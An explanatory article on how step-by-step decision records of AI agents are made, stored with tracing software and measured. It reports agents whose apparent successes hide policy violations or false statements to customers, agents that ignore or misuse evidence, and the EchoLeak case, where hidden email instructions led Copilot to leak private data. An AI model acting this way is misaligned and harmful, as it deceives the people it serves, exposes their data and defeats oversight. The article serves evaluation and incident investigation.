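# Step-by-step decision records of AI agents: how they are made, measured and tested

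## What a decision record is, and how it differs from internals and scores

A decision record is a stored, step-by-step account of what an AI agent received, what it did, what came back and what reason it gave. An agent here is a language model that reads its instructions, chooses an action such as a database search or a payment, sees the result, and chooses again until the task is over. Commercial agents such as Claude and Codex now work this way for hours or even days, according to the abstract of *Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)*, a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They produce many logs, which people read mostly to learn whether the agent succeeded.

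Two other kinds of evidence about agents are better known than decision records. Benchmark scores grade the result of an agent's work. Interpretability research studies a model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its next word. After some definitions, a small example shows how a decision record differs from both.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent through a scaffold, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the scaffold formats the prompt, passes the model's tool calls to the tools, appends each result to the conversation history, and repeats until a stopping condition is met. One turn of this loop is a step. A run is one attempt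 at one task, from the first instruction to the last output, and its trajectory is the ordered sequence of its steps. Runs range from a handful of model calls to thousands of steps, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Some agents also split work among sub-agents.

The loop has a compact formal version. In the notation of Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, the agent at step $t$ receives an observation, which the software encodes as an input $x_t$, and it carries a history $h_t$ from earlier steps. It then picks an action

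$$a_t = \pi(h_t, x_t)$$

where $\pi$, the policy, is whatever turns the history and the input into a choice. The action changes the environment (a database, say, or a website), and the environment returns the next observation. This is close to trivial, but one consequence matters below. Leaving aside the randomness with which models pick their words, anything that moved the agent at step $t$ came from the history, from the current input, or from what the model had learned in training.

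A transcript is the readable log of one run. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* lists its usual contents as the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. The Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, collected 6,390 runs in one exercise on cybersecurity tasks, and many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. But a transcript may hold only part of the decision record. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's instructions come partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw, and a full record needs fields for all of it. Writers use these terms loosely. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, for instance, uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably for the complete record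 of an attempt.

### Two runs with the same ending

Suppose an airline gives its customer-service agent one rule: refund a passenger only if the airline cancelled the flight. A passenger writes, correctly, that the airline cancelled her flight, and asks for a refund. The agent attempts this task twice.

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the booking; the tool returns the fare and the flight number | Opens the booking; the tool returns the fare and the flight number |
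| 2 | Looks up the flight status; the tool returns "cancelled by airline" | Issues the refund; the tool returns a confirmation |
| 3 | Issues the refund; the tool returns a confirmation | Tells the passenger that the money is on its way |
| 4 | Tells the passenger that the money is on its way | |

Just before the refund, the agent writes the same sentence in both runs: "The airline cancelled this flight, so the fare is refundable."

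An outcome score grades only the final result, and Anthropic defines the outcome as the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the score depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Runs A and B get the same score because each ends with one refund for one cancelled flight. More precise criteria would not separate them, because a grader with access only to the final state must give equal grades to equal states.

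This happens on real benchmarks. τ-bench is a widely used test in which a second language model plays the customer and the agent must follow a written company policy. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, examine a run on its successor, τ²-bench, in which a customer with seven reservations asked an agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and earned a perfect 1.0. The authors' own tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then checks the run against them. It gave the same run 85 out of 100. The agent had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, against its instructions, and it had never looked the reservations up again to confirm that the cancellations went through. (The second complaint is softer than it sounds, since the confirming lookup came from a plan that AgentPex had itself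 predicted for the task.)

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to count such cases on τ-bench. They found that between 27% and 78% of reported successes concealed a violation, such as a broken policy or a false statement to the customer. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

A benchmark designer could catch this shortcut by adding a second passenger, whose flight left on time but who claims it didn't. An agent with run B's habits would pay her and lose the point. A refund benchmark ought to include such a passenger. But the designer has to think of the shortcut beforehand, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that even rigorous evaluators can foresee every one as tasks grow longer. And with the second passenger added, the score for the first passenger's correct refund still doesn't show whether the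 agent had checked.

An interpretability researcher would examine the activations inside the model call that issued the refund. They might use a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property off the activations, or patching, which means damaging or restoring part of the computation and watching the output. Aghzal and colleagues used this kind of approach to study a single kind of decision. They ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites and gave it a list of the actions available on each page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. A probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, distinguished these invented actions from valid ones with an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

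No transcript could supply that, but the explanation is partial. The probe's direction lost much of its steering effect after a minor change in how the prompt listed the actions. Patching showed that the action list mattered, but not what about it mattered.

In the refund example, a probe for "this flight is cancelled" might well respond in both runs, because the passenger said so in both. Worse, the difference between the runs is a lookup that run B never made, and a missing call has no activations to inspect. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *From Features to Actions* that interpretability of model internals explains behaviour at a single inference step, while an agent succeeds or fails over a whole trajectory.

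With the decision record, a reader can tell the two runs apart in a few seconds, because run A contains a call to the flight-status tool and run B does not. The difference matters to the airline because the next passenger may be mistaken or lying. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard under which the agent should look up a record when a read-only call can settle the user's claim, and ask the user when no such call can. Run B falls short of this standard even though the refund was correct, because a status lookup is read-only and would have settled the passenger's claim.

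### Action, stated reason and basis

The sentence "The agent refunded her because the system showed a cancellation" combines an action, a reason and a claim about causes in what sounds like a single observation about run A. The action is what the agent did. The stated reason is the agent's own text about why it acted. The basis is the set of inputs that made a difference to the action, whether or not the agent names them.

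The record contains the action and the stated reason. In the example, the stated reason is the same sentence in both runs, although the agent in run A had the airline's status entry and the agent in run B had only the passenger's word. The sentence mentions neither. Run A shows that the agent looked up the flight status before it paid, but this does not establish that the status was the basis for its decision.

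Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked an agent which gene identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in a dataset from which they had deleted that gene. The agent noticed that the gene, PECAM1, was missing but answered PECAM1 anyway because it was the only option left, and the benchmark marked it correct. The transcript shows the agent working on the data, although its answer did not come from the data.

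They also prove that no reading of a single run can rule out this sort of thing. The proof is short and also applies to the refund. Suppose one agent refunds only when the status lookup returns a cancellation, while another looks up the status because its instructions mention it and then refunds everybody. For a passenger whose flight the airline did cancel, both agents can produce run A word for word. Anyone grading from that run alone sees identical text and must give both agents the same grade. The agents differ in how they would have acted if the lookup had returned something else, which didn't happen in this run.

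The basis of a decision depends on what the agent would have done with different evidence. Records can still carry information about it, because the proposition applies only to evaluators who see just the run on the original evidence. Records covering a few hundred passengers, including some whose flights did leave, would show that an agent refunds everybody.

Zhang and Li tested how often agents look at data without relying on it. They edited the data behind 18 biology questions so that the evidence for the right answer disappeared or pointed to another answer. They credited a correct answer only if the agent also reacted to the missing evidence and followed the reversed evidence. Under this rule, Claude agents' accuracy fell from 95% to 41%. Zhang and Li grant that a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology, but most runs that kept the original answer after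 a reversal never mentioned a conflict.

Other work has found similar results in different settings. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents operated a chemistry simulator that produced very long reports. When they had to fetch parts of the report through a table of contents, they computed the correct value about as often as when the scaffold pasted the report in, but they gave that value as their answer less often. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports that agents in scientific investigations usually find the evidence that would distinguish between explanations but often fail to act on it.

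The largest figure comes from Ríos-García and colleagues, who found evidence that agents gathered and then ignored in 68% of traces. I would lean on it less than on the others. A language model did the labelling, from the traces alone, and an agent may use a result without writing that it has. -

An agent's actions can also visibly contradict its stated reasoning. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) fed 14 models corrupted tool results. The models adopted corrupted web-search results 68.0% of the time, and the reasoning traces show agents questioning a result and even stating the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues had agents cancel a named customer's reservation when the search displayed one match but gave a total of two. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 cancelled the displayed reservation in more than half of their runs, and many cited the count in their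 reasoning. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second reservation and then never cancelled. So the gap between noticing a problem and acting on it varies by model, as does how strongly a lookup indicates that the agent relied on the result.

A record is better evidence that an input was not used than that it was. In run B, no flight-status result reached the model, so if the record is complete, the decision was not based on one. Showing that an input was used is harder, partly because inputs overlap. In run A, the agent learned of the cancellation from both the lookup and the passenger, and either might have been enough. Aghzal and colleagues found the same problem when studying a model's internals. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value earlier in the run, and when they corrupted the action list, it recovered the value from its action history.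 Likewise, the agent in run A might still issue the refund if the lookup were deleted. A better test is to rerun the step with the status changed to "departed on time".

Most work on tracing causes in agent runs starts from a failure, but run B has no failure. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) proposes "agentic attribution", which aims to find the factors that led an agent to an action, whether or not anything went wrong.

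### Where the borders blur

Written reasoning belongs to the record, since it is text that the model produced. Yet people constantly use it as a view of the model's internal processing, partly because it is so easy to get. The AI Security Institute's agents used ReAct, which prompts the model to alternate between reasoning and actions, so each action comes with a rationale. Kirgis and colleagues value this text because it often reveals an agent's intent before any action does. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that it is a self-report and can differ from what drove the behaviour. Both can be right, because a plan to cheat is worth knowing about even if the text is generally a poor guide to causes. Where the scaffold keeps the reasoning in the history, it also becomes part of $h_t$ at the next step, so a sentence that explained nothing about one action may help to cause the next.

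*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) proposes applying interpretability to whole trajectories by reading a model's internal representations at each step to find where it starts to go wrong. This would produce a record of internals. Aghzal and colleagues explain that this is difficult because the context grows after every action, so no two steps share a baseline for comparison. When they tried to build matched pairs by removing the valid action the agent had chosen, only 38% of attempts produced an invented action, and the paired runs were no longer comparable after a single step.

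Some graders score an agent by reading its transcript. In Anthropic's example for a refund task, the grader checks the final state of the ticket and the refund. It also requires calls to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. A language model judges whether the agent based its reply on the results of a policy lookup. If the grader also required a flight-status call, run B would fail and run A would pass, so the score would now distinguish them. However, an agent that looks up every flight and refunds everybody would still meet that requirement.

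## What has to be recorded at each step

A four-line summary of run A shows that the agent looked up the flight before issuing the refund, but not exactly what the agent had available when it issued it. The summary leaves out the airline's policy, the passenger's wording, the model version, and the tools the agent could have called but didn't. These come from separate software, often run by different companies, so someone has to collect them deliberately.

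### Inputs, execution and outputs

Kirgis and colleagues divide the log of an evaluation run into inputs, execution and outputs, and label each piece by whether the benchmark, the scaffold or the model produces it.

The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts. The benchmark supplies the task and its constraints, here the passenger's request and the refund rule. The scaffold supplies the tool list, any modules for planning or reading images, and the stopping rules. The model's provider may add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. These sources overlap in practice, because many benchmarks ship with their own scaffold and some providers build tool calling into their request format.

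It is still useful to record where each instruction came from. Kirgis and colleagues list a case in which instructions about when to abstain from answering conflicted with the scaffold's prompts, and accuracy fell. A log that merged everything into one prompt would show the contradiction, but a reader couldn't tell whose prompt to fix.

Execution is the agent loop, and its log holds the model's text and tool calls, along with the results and error messages that come back. Any change to the environment needs its own entry, because a faulty tool can return "Refund confirmed" without making the refund in the airline's payment system. In an evaluation, the harness (the infrastructure that hosts the agent and handles grading) tracks the state of the environment, so it is the natural place to record such changes.

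The outputs to record are the agent's final submission and its grading. A run can end because the agent decides it has finished, or because it hits a step limit, a timeout or a cost cap. The log should record which, because an agent stopped by a cost cap might have been able to do the task. The benchmark's grader may then match the answer against a stored one, run tests, or ask another language model. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision too, because model judges' decisions can vary between readings of the same answer and matching rules can be brittle. If the stored answer for the refund task were wrong, run A would be marked as a failure, and a reader would need the grader's input to see that the agent had done nothing wrong.

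When an agent works for a real airline rather than in a benchmark, the airline writes the policy and the passenger sets the task. There may be no grader, and the only feedback may be a complaint weeks later.

How much of this a reader needs depends on the question. The execution may be enough to show whether an agent can do something at all. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reader also needs the full instructions and constraints to decide whether the agent cheated. Without the airline's policy, nobody can tell from run B's log whether skipping the status lookup broke a rule. They add that such requirements sound obvious but often stop an analysis.

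### One step written out

The refund itself is step 3 of run A. Here is a full record of it, with invented names and values.

| Field | Step 3 of run A |
|---|---|
| Model version | The scaffold asked for "support-model"; "support-model-2026-06-01" answered |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 1,000 tokens of output, no random seed |
| Text the model saw | The system prompt with the refund rule, word for word; the passenger's message; the booking lookup and its full result; the flight-status lookup and its result, "cancelled by airline" |
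| Tools available | get_booking, get_flight_status and issue_refund, each with its description and parameters |
| Stated reason | "The airline cancelled this flight, so the fare is refundable." |
| Action | issue_refund for booking K7QX2M, €212 |
| Permission | The agent's account may refund up to €500 without approval; no person approved this refund |
| Result | "Refund confirmed", with a reference number |
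| Change in the environment | The booking goes from "paid" to "refunded", and the payment system sends €212 |
| Time | Model call from 14:02:07 to 14:02:10; refund call from 14:02:10 to 14:02:11 |

The record needs the exact model version used, because a provider may point a general model name at a newer version without the customer changing anything. It also needs the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, so that anyone running the step again can use the same setting.

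The tool list matters most when the agent did not do something. Run B contains no flight-status lookup. If the agent had that tool, it skipped a check. If the scaffold had failed to load the tool that morning, the agent could not check, and the airline should examine its software. The rest of the transcript could be identical either way.

The permission field distinguishes what the agent was able to do from what a person allowed it to do on this occasion. If a clerk had clicked "approve" before the money was sent, an investigator would also want to know what the clerk saw.

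There is no field for the basis of the decision, which a reader still has to infer or test.

### The rebuild test

A simple test of completeness is whether someone with only the record can rebuild the exact input to the model at step $t$. The scaffold puts that input together from several pieces:

$$p_t = g(s, D, h_t, x_t)$$

Here $s$ is the standing instructions, $D$ is the tool definitions, $h_t$ and $x_t$ are the history and the current input as before, and $g$ is the scaffold's code for combining them. A record passes at step $t$ if it contains $p_t$, or if it contains $s$, $D$, $h_t$, $x_t$ and the version of $g$ that combined them.

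Storing $p_t$ whole is safer but takes much more space, because every input repeats the history before it. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Over 1,000 steps, the whole inputs come to 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000), or about 250 million tokens, while the additions alone come to 500,000. This makes it very tempting to store only the additions and rely on rebuilding the inputs later. A safeguard that takes little space is to also store a hash of each input, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. If the rebuilt text has the same hash, the rebuilding worked.

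If a record passes the test, a reader can use it to support claims about absence, such as the claim that no flight-status result reached the model in run B, and to replay the step from the right starting point. The test doesn't cover everything in the table, though. A record could reproduce the input to step 3 perfectly and contain nothing about who approved the refund or whether the money moved.

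Many ordinary software practices make a record fail. For example, a model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on a long run the scaffold drops old messages or replaces them with a summary. Suppose the passenger keeps the conversation going and the agent issues the refund at step 40. The model's input at that step may have contained only the summary "customer reports cancelled flight", but a reader who finds a status lookup at step 2 of the log would assume that the agent still had the result. Rebuilding step 40 requires a record of the summary and the point at which it replaced the original messages.

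Tool output raises a similar problem. The log contains more than the model saw if the scaffold trims a long result before the model reads it but the log keeps the full version, and less if the logging software trims the result afterwards. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because it doesn't observe all the error messages in the terminal. Someone who read the complete terminal log would think that the agent had ignored the errors. The record should hold both the raw output and whatever part of it went to the model.

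A scaffold may build a prompt just before sending it, by filling a template with the current date, the passenger's loyalty status and a paragraph from the airline's policy manual. The template's text isn't enough to rebuild that prompt later. Adding an identifier for the policy page isn't enough either if somebody has since edited the page, because the identifier now leads to wording the agent never saw.

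The airline may also be unable to record some of the input. If a provider adds a system prompt on its own servers, the airline can rebuild the request it sent but not the text the model received. (Some providers also withhold the model's raw reasoning.) An unrecorded system prompt can contain the whole cause of a problem. Ezell and colleagues recount how, in May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users' messages and Grok's replies alone would not have explained this, because the instruction that caused it appeared in neither.

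Each sub-agent has its own input, so the test applies to each one separately. Suppose the refund agent delegates the status check and the sub-agent replies "flight cancelled". The main agent's input is easy to rebuild because that reply is in its history. But the refund rule depends on who cancelled. If the sub-agent had read "cancelled by passenger" and left out "by passenger", the error is in the sub-agent's record, which the main agent's log may not include.

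Finally, a busy service may keep only a sample of its runs. For a run outside the sample there is nothing to rebuild.

### How tracing software stores a run

Companies mostly collect these records with tracing software, which engineers developed to follow a request through many connected programs. Its basic unit is the span, which records a piece of work with a name, a start, an end and a set of fields called attributes. Spans nest inside one another to form a trace, so a span for the whole run can contain spans for each model call and tool call.

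OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names and formats for this kind of data, including a set of conventions for generative AI. Under its naming rules, a trace of run A might look like this:

```
invoke_agent refund-agent
    chat support-model
    execute_tool get_booking
    chat support-model
    execute_tool get_flight_status
    chat support-model
    execute_tool issue_refund
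    chat support-model
```

The last model call writes the message to the passenger. The conventions have no span for a step, so a reader has to pair each model call with the tool call that follows it. A tool call identifier helps, since it can appear in both the model's request and the tool's execution span.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* give each attribute a requirement level for tracing tools. Only two attributes are required on every model call: the type of operation and the provider's name. Even the provider's name is a best guess, because many companies offer models through an interface that copies OpenAI's.

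The tool must also record the type of error if the call failed, the requested model if it is available, and the random seed if the request included one. The model version that answered, the temperature and the token counts are "recommended".

The text itself is "opt-in", which means that a tracing tool records it only if the user turns this on. The text includes the system instructions, the messages sent to and from the model, the tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tool calls. When the agent searches a collection, it also includes the query and documents. The conventions state that tracing tools should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because these are often large and sensitive.

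OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which cover the outer span for the whole agent, follow the same pattern. They require the operation and the provider, plus the agent's name and version when available, and make the messages opt-in.

Under the defaults, the trace of run A has its eight spans with their times, the models and probably the token counts. This is enough to tell run A from run B, because run B's trace has no span for get_flight_status. But the trace doesn't contain what the lookup returned, so an agent that read "departed on time" and issued the refund anyway would leave the same sequence of spans. The passenger's message, the stated reason and the amount of the refund are missing too.

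Even the missing span in run B doesn't prove that the agent skipped the status lookup. An airline's own code may run the lookup directly, and automatic tracing doesn't always cover such tools. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add those spans by hand, but if nobody did, a lookup could leave no span. Developers can check for this by turning on the recording of input messages, because the result of a lookup would normally appear in the input to the next model call.

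With all the opt-in text switched on, the record comes close to passing the rebuild test. The conventions require the messages to be in the order in which the application sent them to the model, and recording them at every call would capture a shortened history as the model received it. A few gaps remain:

- Tracing tools may let users filter or truncate the messages. A truncated message fails the test even though the record still follows the conventions.
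- For a document that the agent retrieved, the recommended minimum is an identifier and a relevance score. The text isn't part of that minimum, so an edit to the airline's policy page the next day could make the retrieval entry useless.
- The conventions want certain attributes ready at the start of a span so that software can use them to decide which traces to keep. For a model call they are the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of them says how the call will turn out. A service that decides at that moment will keep disastrous refunds at the same rate as routine ones.

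For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive content, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the span. The upload software should run whether or not the trace is sampled, so it could preserve a run's text even when the service discards its spans. But the conventions don't yet define a common way to record those references and have only a to-do note in its place, so two companies could both follow the recommendation and link their text to their traces in incompatible ways.

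All of this describes version 1.40, as officially documented in April 2026. Its status was "Development", so the attributes could still change, and they have been changing quickly. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added the details of tool calls, version 1.40 added the span for document retrieval, and version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens. The old documentation pages now contain only a notice directing readers to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August.

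Two traces that both follow OpenTelemetry can be hard to compare, because they can differ in which fields they have and whether they contain any of the text. Version 1.37 renamed the provider field, among other changes, but tracing tools that already used version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep producing the old format unless the user asks for the new one.

### What an investigator would ask for

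The conventions grew out of monitoring, where the usual questions are whether a service is slow, expensive or broken. Ezell and colleagues start from a different question, namely what someone would need in order to explain why an agent caused harm. They borrow from the investigation of accidents in fields such as aviation, and sort the possible causes into three groups. Some lie in the system, such as its training, its system prompt or its scaffold. Others lie in the context, such as a vague task or a malicious web page. The rest are what they call cognitive errors, for instance when an agent overlooks an input or misreads it. (They are careful to add that this is a way to classify visible mistakes and doesn't imply a human-like mind.)

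Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as their worked example. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public advisories describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. They write that investigators would need the email that Copilot read, the intermediate prompts, its outputs and its reasoning to find out. Investigators would also need the documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences to judge whether the fix was adequate.

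They derive a list with three parts from the possible causes: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Their activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and parsers in the scaffold and any second model that checks the first one's work.

They also separate what should go into an incident report from what a company should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report would name the exact model and system version, the tools and their versions, and runtime details such as temperature and seed where these aren't sensitive. It could also include a redacted log. The company would keep the complete log, a history of changes to the model and the scaffold, and a detailed account of how the agent used each tool.

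Here is how the main items on their list compare with version 1.40 of the conventions.

| What investigators need | What OpenTelemetry's conventions capture |
|---|---|
| Prompts, web pages and other text given to the model | Opt-in |
| The model's replies and planned actions | Opt-in |
| The model's reasoning | No attribute of its own; at best part of the opt-in output messages |
| Inputs and outputs of filters, parsers and other scaffold parts | No defined span |
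| Exact model version | Recommended |
| Temperature and seed | Temperature recommended; seed required if the request set one |
| Changes to the model or scaffold over time | The agent's version, when available; no change log |
| What the agent sent to a tool and got back | Opt-in |
| Tool version | None; the tool's name, type and description are recommended |
| How the agent gained access to the tool | None |
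| State of the tool before, during and after use | None |
| Errors and their causes | Type of error required; no attribute for the cause |
| Timestamps | On every span |

Much of the difference between the columns comes from settings. A company that switches on the opt-in attributes and stores the results gets most of an activity log. Developers can also add their own attributes, but an investigator comparing several companies would then have to learn what each company's attributes mean.

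Tool state is harder to record because it may never pass through the model. Ezell and colleagues give the contents of a shopping cart as an example, and also describe a browser agent that leaves a log of screenshots. If the agent or the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session, the current session's screenshots may not show it. Even a complete record of what the model saw would leave this out, so someone has to query the tool directly or ask the user, who may be the only one with access to the browser settings.

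The list is a reasoned proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it is sufficient. Ezell and colleagues had only public information about EchoLeak, so they could say which records were missing but couldn't check whether those records would have established the cause. Both columns also contain little about approval. The closest item is how an agent gained access to a tool, which would show that the refund agent held valid credentials for the payment system. The airline would need a separate field to record whether a clerk looked at this particular refund before it went out.

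## Measuring the course of a run

An airline that keeps full records of thousands of refunds can turn them into process measures, which are numbers that describe the course of a run instead of its final result. The airline first splits each transcript into steps and labels each step by its kind of action. A program can then count the steps of each kind, check their order, find loops and repeats, and measure how far the run differs from earlier successful runs.

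Labelling steps takes some judgment, and coders who agree about what an agent did may still label it differently. In run A, the agent looks up the flight status before it pays. One coder might call this step "exploration" because the agent is gathering information, while another might call it "verification" because the lookup checks the passenger's claim. Run A would then have no verification steps by the first coder's count and one by the second's.

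### Labelling the steps

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to settle such questions for coding agents. Its software, also called AgentLens, sorts steps into exploration (reading and searching files), implementation (editing them), verification (running tests, or re-reading a file after an edit) and orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning). The name of the tool the agent used isn't enough to choose a label, because coding agents do much of their work through terminal commands. When all terminal commands got the same label, 70 to 80% of the steps in the reference runs fell into one category. The label therefore also depends on the command and on the agent's earlier steps. For example, reading a test file is exploration before the first edit but can be verification afterwards.

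These rules matched the consensus of seven annotators on 93.8% of steps. Most disagreements were about steps where an agent reread a file after an edit, which could be a check or the start of more exploring.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) present a much finer scheme, called Act·ONOMY, in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*. Its 10 actions, such as planning, retrieval, evaluating and reflecting, divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower categories. They built it from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers. The labels apply to phrases in the agent's reasoning and actions, so one step can have several. For example, a 10-step coding run received 33 labels.

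When two of the paper's authors labelled 20 new sentences, they agreed more on actions than on the finer sub-actions, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, of 0.87 and 0.72 respectively. Those sentences came from papers, which are tidier than transcripts. Because the labels are applied to the agent's own words, the numbers also partly measure how much an agent writes. SWE-agent had a larger share of "executing" labels than HyperAgent, another coding system (29.5% against 17.3%), and a smaller share of "reasoning" labels (15.7% against 24.0%). Gao and colleagues note that these gaps may be partly due to differences in the systems' workflows and in the sampled bugs.

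A researcher can also start without any labels. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four tasks in astrophysics and genomics, each with a published specialist model that the agent could run. They had a language model read every run and describe it in free text along six dimensions:

- the result
- the root error, if there was one
- how the agent used the specialist model
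- how it verified its answer
- how it planned and explored
- how well it executed the work

Software grouped similar descriptions, and the language model merged the groups into at most eight categories per dimension. This method can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. But each run gets only one category per dimension, so the categories don't show the order of its steps. The language model also received facts about the run's score, which could have influenced its descriptions.

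The answer to even a simple question, such as whether an agent ran a certain program, can depend on the counting rule. One of the four tasks was an astronomy quiz on which the specialist model, AstroSage, did worse than the agents' own models, so the best choice was to ignore it. Wiedmann and colleagues found that 66.1% of runs had executed AstroSage when they counted only commands that named its location, and 99.8% when they also counted scripts that loaded it.

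### A reference made from successful runs

Measuring how far a run strays requires a standard to compare it with. AgentLens builds this standard from several successful runs, because there may be more than one good way to do the task. It merges the runs into a prefix tree acceptor, a kind of map in which runs share a path while their steps match and branch where they differ. Suppose two successful refund agents both open the booking, and then one looks up the flight status while the other searches the airline's list of cancellations. Their map would have one shared step followed by two branches.

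The software counts two steps as equivalent if, for instance, they touch the same function, overlap in at least 30% of the lines, or are search commands with similar wording.

Sahoo and colleagues applied this to runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must repair a real bug in an open-source project and tests check the repair. Eight models worked in the same scaffold, OpenHands. Of the 60 tasks, 47 had the five successful runs they required for a reference, which left 1,815 runs to score. Each run was excluded from the reference used to score it.

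AgentLens computes four signals for each run:

- Structural alignment compares the run with the closest path on the map. If an eight-step run matches all six steps of the path in order, its recall is 6/6 and its precision is 6/8. Their harmonic mean is 0.86.
- Set coverage is the share of steps on the whole map that the run matched in any order. A run that matches 12 of 15 gets 0.80.
- Coherence measures whether the agent moved forward through the work or kept going back. This signal doesn't use the map.
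- The temporal profile divides the run into thirds and compares the mix of labels in each third with the reference. It falls if, say, the agent does its testing first and its exploring last.

The formula for coherence is

$$\Phi_{\text{coh}} = \frac{p + c}{p + c + b + \epsilon} \times \left(1 - \frac{r}{T}\right)$$

where $p$ is the number of moves forward (such as from exploration to implementation), $c$ the number of moves into orchestration, $b$ the number of moves back, $r$ the number of blind retries, and $T$ the number of transitions between steps. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero.

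A clean run might have four steps: explore, explore, implement, verify. Of its three transitions, one stays within exploration and doesn't count toward the fraction, and the other two go forward. With no moves back and no retries, the score is 2/2 × (1 − 0/3) = 1.0.

The paper's messy run has six moves forward, four transitions within the same kind of work, two moves back, and a cluster of four identical edits that count as blind retries. The fraction is 6/8, or 0.75. Four retries in 12 transitions give a second factor of 0.67, so the score is 0.50. (The paper prints 0.51. Its example for the temporal profile is also slightly off, since the divergences it lists would give 0.98 by its own formula and it prints 0.92.)

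If we apply these labels to the refund agents, run A explores twice, implements and then reports to the passenger, while run B explores only once before doing the same. Both get a coherence of 1.0, since run B's steps are still in order even though it goes straight to the refund without checking.

The map can show the difference. If it consists of run A alone, run B matches three of its four steps and gets a coverage of 0.75. But AgentLens builds its maps from runs that passed, and run B passed too. Once run B is on the map, the next agent that skips the lookup will match a path exactly.

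The combined score, with every signal on a scale from 0 to 100, is

$$f = 0.20\,\Phi_{\text{struct}} + 0.15\,\Phi_{\text{cov}} + 0.30\,\Phi_{\text{coh}} + 0.35\,\Phi_{\text{temp}}$$

The weights are the combination that best separated passing from failing runs in a search on 278 separate pilot runs. This is a slightly odd way to choose weights for a score of process quality, since the score is most interesting where process and result disagree, but it does at least tie the score to run outcomes.

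On the main set, the score separated passing from failing runs with an AUC of 0.77. Comparing each run with the most similar successful run did better, at 0.81. Sahoo and colleagues prefer the map because it also shows where a run left the known paths. They report that none of the four signals separates the groups significantly on its own. This is surprising, because AUCs between 0.65 and 0.73 would usually be significant with 1,815 runs.

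### Passing the tests through a poor process

The main finding of the paper is about "Lucky Passes", successful runs with a low process score. To find them, Sahoo and colleagues use a different score from $f$:

$$q = 0.25\,C + 0.25\,K + 0.18\,S + 0.12\,W + 0.10\,A + 0.10\,O$$

$C$ is coverage of the closest path, $K$ is coherence, $S$ is the share of the reference's kinds of work that appear in the run, $W$ is the similarity in the order of labels, and $A$ is structural alignment. $O$ is 100 if the tests passed and 0 if not. A passing run is "Ideal" at 70 or above, "Solid" from 47 to 70, and "Lucky" below 47.

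Of 1,136 passing runs, 229 were Ideal (20.2%), 785 were Solid (69.1%) and 122 were Lucky (10.7%). Further rules divided the Lucky runs by what seemed to be wrong with them:

| Kind of Lucky Pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests accepted | 41 |
| Short run with no verification | 19 |
| Valid fix by an unusual route | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

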